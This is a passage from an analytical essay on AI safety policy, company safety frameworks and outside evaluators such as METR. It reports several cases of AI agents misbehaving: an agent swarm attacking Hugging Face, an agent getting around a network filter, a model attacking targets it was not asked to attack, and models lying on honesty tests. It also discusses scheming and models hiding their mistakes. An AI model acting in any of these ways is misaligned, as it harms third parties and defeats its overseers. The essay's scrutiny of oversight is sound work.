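Federal officials gave the existing practice of model testing a new purpose. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST soon after the 2023 order, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. That October, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* made the institute the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing. Its staff were to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, among other dangers.

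In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre's new role was to help American companies innovate and to resist burdensome foreign rules.

CAISI remained part of NIST and the industry's government contact, and it still tested models for risks of cyberattack and of biological and chemical weapons. Its new work mainly concerned competitors. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* included evaluating Chinese models, and in September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in both performance and security.

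A test of whether a hacker can hijack a model is much the same for a Chinese model as for an American one. But a bad result gives an American developer a reason to fix its model, while a bad result for DeepSeek gives buyers a reason to choose an American model instead. This is close to the kind of takeover Foucault described. The change was smaller than the institute's old and new names suggest, though, because the old institute had also worked on national security.

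Congress has since considered giving CAISI a third role, as a regulator, though Lutnick had presented the centre as an escape from regulation. A discussion draft of June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have written the centre into law with $100 million a year for three years, as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports. The centre would also have overseen binding rules for the largest developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

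### A one-page accord and a federal bill

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company promises. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks it, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

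None of the four layers includes publishing anything, and red-teaming, which was prominent in the 2023 commitments, doesn't appear by name. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The structure looks more like the rules for financial reporting than anything from an AI laboratory. Under those rules, managers maintain controls, outside auditors assess them, and an independent board committee oversees the auditors. DiMaggio and Powell would have expected professionals to carry such methods from one field to another.

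Like the companies in 2023, the signatories left room for legislation, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They wrote this seven months after the White House had helped to stop Utah's bill.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, is the most serious attempt at a federal statute. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill keeps the company framework and the report on each new model. Large developers would need an independent audit every year, instead of every six months as in the June draft, and could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

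The bill departs from company practice in two places. First, developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation* to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, as well as whether they had kept their promises. Second, the bill includes a power that had no counterpart in company routines. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for a renewable 90 days on a full one.

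The test of "good enough" is weaker than it sounds. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth B dollars a year to its users and has a probability p of causing D dollars of damage in that year. Read literally, the model passes whenever

B > pD.

With a benefit (B) of $5 billion and damage (D) of $1 billion, it passes even if the disaster is certain. The official in charge could write stricter rules, and putting a high value on lives would change the calculation. But developers would supply most of the benefit estimates and are unlikely to make them low.

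Frameworks would also have to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry practices. A regulator who wanted to know what those were would be back with the companies.

In its July form, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, but the full text was still unreleased as of 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA, whose members include large technology companies, wants a single national standard instead. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce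 it in a House with a Democratic majority.

### Did legislators borrow, or did companies dictate?

The charitable explanation is that legislators had no tests of their own, the technology was changing quickly, and the companies already had procedures that a statute could make compulsory. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe methods, since any that officials wrote down would soon be obsolete. I find this persuasive about methods, but it doesn't show that the companies' procedures worked. Gallagher reports that even the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found the effectiveness of company frameworks uncertain. In 2025 legislators could know that the frameworks existed and that companies could operate under them, but not whether they prevented any harm.

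Gallagher thinks lawmakers kept the industry's approach because no bill that replaced it could pass. The drafting history gives her considerable support, since the proposals repeatedly changed in developers' favor. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which included a ban on unreasonable risk, and the state's next bill lost its audit requirements before it passed. New York's bill also lost its ban on unreasonable risk, and its maximum fines were cut by nine-tenths. The review period in the June 2026 order was cut by two-thirds.

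When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed *California SB 53* (2025), which also puts its main duties on the largest developers. The California Legislature acknowledged in that bill's findings that smaller companies' models may need further legislation. His stated objection therefore can't explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. SB 1047's ban and liability provisions, which the companies had fought, can explain the difference. He may also have thought, regardless of any lobbying, that nobody knew how to measure an "unreasonable" risk.

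But companies did not simply dictate the terms. Illinois added audits that some industry groups disliked, Meta refused the EU's Code, and the FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stricter state laws. Safety advocates were also already proposing the basic form of the legislation, so companies did not need to. Two years after Barnes described her plan for mandatory standards, AI safety campaigners sponsored a bill along those lines.

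Even the newest idea, the licensed private verifiers that SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both rely on, came partly from industry. It resembles a scheme that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Gallagher recommends the same scheme as a remedy for companies writing their own rules.

My best guess is that safety planners supplied the form of these laws, companies supplied most of the content, and legislators added reporting duties, penalties and, more recently, audits. Companies had most influence over what was left out, but the records on this are poor. They show that the audits were dropped from SB 53, but not who asked for that or what the sponsors got in return.

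## Whether test results change what companies do

The new state laws require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. This matters only if a framework sometimes requires something the company would rather avoid, such as holding back a finished model.

### Counting kept promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 15 companies had kept the promises they made in 2023 and whether Apple had kept those it made in 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers or reports its safety evaluations. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores,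 and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 25 points out of 30, and Apple came last with four. The worst results concerned the security of model weights, the files a thief would need in order to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The higher figure can't be right, because they also report that no company scored above two-thirds, so the average could be at most

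5 × 66.7% / 16 ≈ 20.8%.

Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that make neither got the points automatically. Some companies with low scores may have done work they didn't publish, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. On red-teaming, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered every risk on the White House's list. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had good commercial reasons to do that anyway.

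None of the 30 questions is about whether a test result changed a decision. The closest is about whether the company reports the adversarial testing it used to judge a model fit for release. A company could test thoroughly, publish everything and get full marks even if it launched every model on schedule regardless of the results. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without their promises.

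### Results that collided with a launch

Gallagher describes cases in which a model seemed to break its company's written rule. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that in June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with a general statement about applying acceptance criteria to each risk.

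OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its cyber capability "High", the level below "Critical". Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet its framework's standard, but called the wording ambiguous. It had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted it had no robust way to test for this, so the lack of a test helped the launch go ahead.

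Google's case is less certain. That same month it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and raised its score on a reasoning benchmark to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". It first answered Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, by citing the older model's evaluations, and later said it had also run further tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, which is plausible but unproven.

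The company launched in all these cases. But the Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its list isn't a fair sample of decisions. If a company quietly held back a model after a bad result, the case would probably never reach the list.

### Rewriting the rule

A company can also avoid a conflict between a test result and a launch by changing the rule beforehand. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how often companies change their frameworks without telling readers. Zhu collected the public frameworks of twelve developers. Seven had published at least two labelled versions: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven.

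For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what had to happen after a given result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A change counted as partially announced if the account named the subject but not the direction or substance of the change, and as silent if the account did not mention the subject.

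If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partially announced ones, the two rates of undisclosed change are

strict = (S + P)/M and lenient = S/M.

Companies made 118 of the 392 changes silently and partially announced another 134. The unannounced share is 30% by the lenient count and 64% by the strict count, which includes the partially announced changes. These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions.

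Across all seven companies, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. By the strict standard, they did not disclose 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So there is little sign that companies failed to mention weakenings at all more often than strengthenings, but they did describe weakenings more vaguely. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by AI progress speeding up "e.g. 2x" from its 2020–2024 rate. It removed that figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

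The rates give every change the same weight. Meta announced in its changelog that it had changed the consequence of a "high" risk rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". That change bears directly on whether a test can stop a launch, so it matters more here than dozens of unannounced changes about meetings and review dates.

The coding behind these percentages is also uncertain. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. A Claude model, made by one of the companies under study, helped with the first round, and other runs of Claude models did all the reliability checks. Two of the checking models agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but their agreement on whether a company had announced a change was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell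 from 53% to 30% and the strict rate from 67% to 64%. Counting by section of the document instead of by single commitment lowers the strict rate to 49%. Zhu had no figures for other industries to compare these with, and doesn't claim that the companies meant to hide anything.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-documented rule change is Anthropic's. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, the company committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to make them safe. A year later, it revised the policy to say that if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" and could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu counts this as an unannounced weakening. But Anthropic hadn't given up the pledge, which its *Responsible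 Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

The 2024 revision also changed the role of autonomous replication, the ability that Barnes's team had tested for first. Reaching that threshold would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered called for stricter safeguards. In the same revision, it doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, after finishing one round three days late by its own account (Anthropic, 2026). It said the shorter interval led to rushed testing.

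The policy did affect Anthropic's products in May 2025. The company could no longer make a good case that its newest model was unlikely to help people with modest expertise build biological or chemical weapons, so it switched on stricter safeguards called ASL-3. These included *classifiers*, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

Karnofsky (2026), who was by then working full-time on the policy at Anthropic, describes what this involved in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the running product, customers complained when harmless requests were blocked, and someone had to decide who should be exempt. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic wouldn't have become so resistant to jailbreaks on these topics without something like the policy. He isn't a neutral witness, because he helped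 invent such policies, but companies don't usually annoy paying customers just to look responsible. In this case, Anthropic changed the product in response to a test result and kept selling it.

Later thresholds would have required much more. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. He writes that he saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without something close to a pause, perhaps for years. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026.

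Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company alone might be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place, and the research institute RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced.

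Another reason Karnofsky gives is that, under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down alone. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. If he is right, attaching a severe consequence to a test can make a company less honest about the result. His remedy was to remove the consequence. Another option, which Gallagher and others propose, is to have somebody other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

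Anthropic didn't give up every promise to delay. It will still hold back a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it keeps a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument for its own. It will then delay until its protections match theirs.

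Suppose there are five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong protections. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they do. Neither promise applies in what is probably the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. In April Anthropic clarified that it "remain[s] free" to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, which had never been in doubt.

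Anthropic has replaced the pledge with published goals for its safety work and regular reports on risk. It calls these goals public targets rather than hard commitments. By April it had met two, launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Neither goal seems likely to delay a product. Karnofsky replies that the old policy worked mainly because staff knew the company's leaders had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. He thinks embarrassment and poor performance reviews will still motivate people, though he admits it is an open question whether the new goals will work as well.

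### Was it a promise?

The critics' main complaint is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic may now release a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has done so first. He asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't keep. Gallagher thinks the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. She also thinks existing laws can't deal with a company that changes its own rules, and notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

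Karnofsky answers that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, and had said it might if competitors made no similar commitments. He complains that people treated a first draft as a "sacred cow", but concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The older texts support the critics, since Anthropic plainly called the policy a commitment in them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund also describe it as a commitment to pause.

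The two sides largely agree about what companies will do. Karnofsky, who helped design the if-then rule, doesn't believe that any leading AI company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. His admission is stronger evidence than the suspicions of people who never trusted the rule.

It is harder to say why Anthropic acted when it did. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that promises by one company made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In its headline, Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* linked the change to threats from the US Department of Defense. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision for about a year, so unless the threats went back that far, they could have affected only the timing.

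Anthropic's reference to the political climate fits the institutional account, which predicts weaker frameworks when legislation becomes less likely. But a company that mainly feared a catastrophe might also give up on pausing by itself once it lost hope that governments would make other companies stop too.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI has twice held something back after a bad result. On 7 August 2026 it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given a model that rating. Two days later it began releasing Astra, at first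 to a limited set of organisations.

OpenAI restricted what Astra would do more than who could use it. The company planned to offer the model to paying ChatGPT users within days, in a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rating therefore led to safeguards and at most a short delay. OpenAI's earlier planned launch date would show whether there was any delay.

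OpenAI gave up more in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the public release planned for October after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This contradicts any claim that companies only run tests alongside decisions they have already made.

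But OpenAI had other bad news besides the tests. In July a swarm of its agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026), the company then paused other training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. By the time it shelved GPT-6.1, a senator had opened an inquiry into the July attack.

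The incidents make the decision weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities. In the earlier invented example, a delay raised the chance that a company puts safety first from 50% to 91%, because few revenue-first companies would have delayed. After two public failures and a Senate inquiry, almost any company would be more cautious. If 60% of safety-first companies and 30% of revenue-first companies would then delay, a delay would raise the chance to only 67%.

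Each of the three decisions has several possible explanations besides concern about catastrophe, and most of the evidence that would distinguish between them is in company files.

| | Anthropic drops its pledge | OpenAI restricts Astra | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | A vaguer promise is harder to enforce | A user's cyberattack could lead to lawsuits | Another incident during an official inquiry would be costly |
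| Security | Staff can work on protections they can finish | Criminals could use the full model | The model could damage OpenAI's own systems |
| Publicity | Explains little, since the change drew criticism | An alarming rating can advertise the model, as Leicht argues | Caution might repair a damaged reputation |
| Competition | Rivals would continue during a pause | Selected customers might pay for special access | Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions |
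| Evidence that would help | Dated drafts, legal advice, and whether Anthropic restores the pledge if rivals make one | Who gets full access, at what price, and whether the limits survive a rival's release | A pass mark set before the test, and the scores of models that OpenAI did release |

OpenAI released Astra and has published how often the model caused unrequested damage in the company's mock workplaces. Comparing that rate with GPT-6.1's could help explain its decision about GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.1 did clearly worse on the same test, the result probably influenced the decision. If it did about as well, the summer's incidents are a better explanation.

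### Has an outside test ever stopped a model?

The adviser to ControlAI knew of no outside evaluation that had forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model. The decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with this. OpenAI based its two decisions on its own tests and on incidents, and the stricter safeguards of May 2025 came after Anthropic itself judged that it could no longer rule out the risk.

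Outsiders played some part. Hugging Face, which was the victim of the July attack rather than an evaluator, made it public four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days later. OpenAI may have waited for METR's findings, or the timing may be a coincidence. OpenAI's messages to METR that month could show which.

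The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and got a result that might be expected to stop a launch. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported these figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), more than three weeks after the launch. If OpenAI knew the figures beforehand, it released the model anyway. It could reasonably reply that the public would get the model with the classifiers on.

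The adviser's claim is strongest for launch dates. It is harder to defend if "restrict" includes small changes, because outside red-teamers look for jailbreaks before a release so that the developer can block them. People don't usually call these fixes restrictions, but they do restrict users who wanted the blocked answers.

The absence of delays is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose outsiders have tested 30 models before release, and that each model had a 5% chance of a fault serious enough to justify a delay. The chance that none of the 30 had such a fault is

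0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%.

A perfectly effective system of outside testing could therefore have delayed nothing so far. As models become more dangerous, this excuse gets weaker.

An outside test can delay a launch only if it finishes before the launch. Under Anthropic's current procedure, outside reviewers receive a risk report within a week of when the company's board does and have 30 days to comment publicly, so the board may finish its review before they do. Anthropic hopes to have the outside review come before the board's, but doesn't yet require it.

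## Who pays for, admits and controls outside evaluators

Outside reviewers can comment on one of Anthropic's risk reports only after Anthropic sends it to them. Nearly all outside evaluation likewise depends on the company granting access. An evaluator needs access to the model and to records of how the company built it, money, qualified staff, and permission to publish its findings. An AI company can influence all four, so an evaluator may be independent of the company in one respect but not in another.

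ARC had limited access when it tested GPT-4. It couldn't train the model further and, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, still needed to test the final version before it could reliably judge what the released model could do. In September 2026 METR, which grew out of ARC's testing team, examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. METR took no payment, but publication was the weak point because, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic could review and edit the public summary before METR approved the final text.

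Evaluators are also short of people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands (CNBC, 2026). Two METR employees and a contractor investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. A team that small has to choose which records to read and depends on the company's engineers to tell it where to look.

### How much an evaluator can see

Charnock and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access:

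- At the first level, evaluators have "black-box" access, meaning that they send the model prompts and read its answers. The company tells them very little else.
- At the second, they have "grey-box" access, which opens up part of the model's workings, and the company gives them substantial information about it.
- At the third, they have "white-box" access to the model's internals and comprehensive information.

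Suppose a model sometimes deletes the evidence of its own mistakes. Early in training it did this once in every 1,000 tasks. The developer trained it to stop, and the finished model does it once in 10,000. An outside team with black-box access gives the finished model 300 tasks. Its chance of seeing the behaviour even once is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%.

The first team could honestly report that it had found nothing, but a team with records of 100,000 early training tasks has about 100 examples to find. It can also examine how the developer responded, and whether the model learned to leave the evidence alone or only to delete it less visibly.

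Apollo Research makes a similar argument about *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. It thinks tests of the finished model won't be enough, and wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, training tasks, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it plans to do such work itself, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who does it.

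An evaluator with plenty of access may still have to take the company's word for some things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore grades audits by how much assurance they give. Its four levels run from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An auditor working at the lowest level could easily miss that the company had handed over a safer version of the model than the one it meant to sell.

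### The September pledges and a business partner

An *embedded evaluator* is a third party that works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on all the leading developers to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", as Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same.

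Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

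Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: leading AI companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and the evaluator shouldn't accept payment that depends on its findings.

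Ordinary fees pass this test. The business relationship is harder to reconcile with it, because Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture also helps other firms adopt AI, so a damning report on Claude could hurt its sales. But a large consultancy can survive losing one evaluation contract much more easily than a small nonprofit can. Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too, and the arrangement isn't exclusive on either side.

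### METR inside Anthropic

METR's negotiations took longer. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. On 14 October METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

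CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto a report but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

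Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR alone is in the top tier, with the best terms. In the lowest tier, the biology specialists at SecureBio review one chapter of a risk report and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. In October, Accenture, which Anthropic pays, still had more limited access and publication rights than METR, which it does not pay.

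Companies have secrets worth protecting, and evaluators can fail to keep them safe. In August METR disclosed that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole an access key for public models. Anthropic's agreement covers only the small METR team inside the company and bars the rest of METR's staff from the work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents most of METR's staff from checking their six colleagues' conclusions.

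### What METR could publish

On 5 November METR released two reports based on extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. The project began before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded-evaluator programme, but it is still good evidence of what such access can produce.

METR carried out its assessment from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's system card for a recent model, Haiku 5.5, had given a figure of 1.7. METR explained that its estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. An evaluator who could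 test only the models on sale would not have found the higher rate.

But readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing evidence matters because the estimate is sensitive to the method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

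McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. This reason is plausible but also convenient, since the same redactions protect the public from a race and Anthropic from its competitors. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each consideration counted.

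It is unclear whether Anthropic would rather have kept METR's finding about speed quiet. The finding was awkward because Anthropic's chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. Leicht's point that alarming results can serve as advertising applies here too.

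The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is better evidence of independence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Karnofsky had described enormous pressure inside the company to say no on this sort of question. METR gave a less comfortable answer, and Anthropic had no power to suppress it. However, the disagreement was partial and came more than three months after the date of the models in question.

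### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

The two men say that OpenAI objected to their dealings with outsiders. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to safety organisations. He took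 this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied.

OpenAI gave a different reason. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, but didn't say what the breach was.

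The two accounts partly overlap. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said at the time that the misconduct went further. So contact with an evaluator seems to have been at least part of the complaint, and the dispute is mainly about whether the researchers had permission to share the information. The company's written instructions to Korbak and his messages to METR could largely settle this. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fired the researchers over a security breach or used the allegation as a pretext.

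The dismissals may have affected evaluators, whatever the motive. Balesni told his followers that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He had good reason to present OpenAI in a bad light. But an employee who had read both sides' statements still wouldn't know which conversations with METR were safe, so a cautious employee would avoid them all.

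Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Six weeks later OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could work secretly against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice.
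- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to find out what they miss.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

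All this is much closer to Charnock's third level than to the first. Depending on the task, the assessors can see source code, training data, unreleased versions of models and monitoring records. METR can set its own priorities within the run the agreement covers. According to the institutional account, evaluators without independent access would mostly review procedures. These four will examine models and training directly, which Illinois's new law doesn't require auditors to do.

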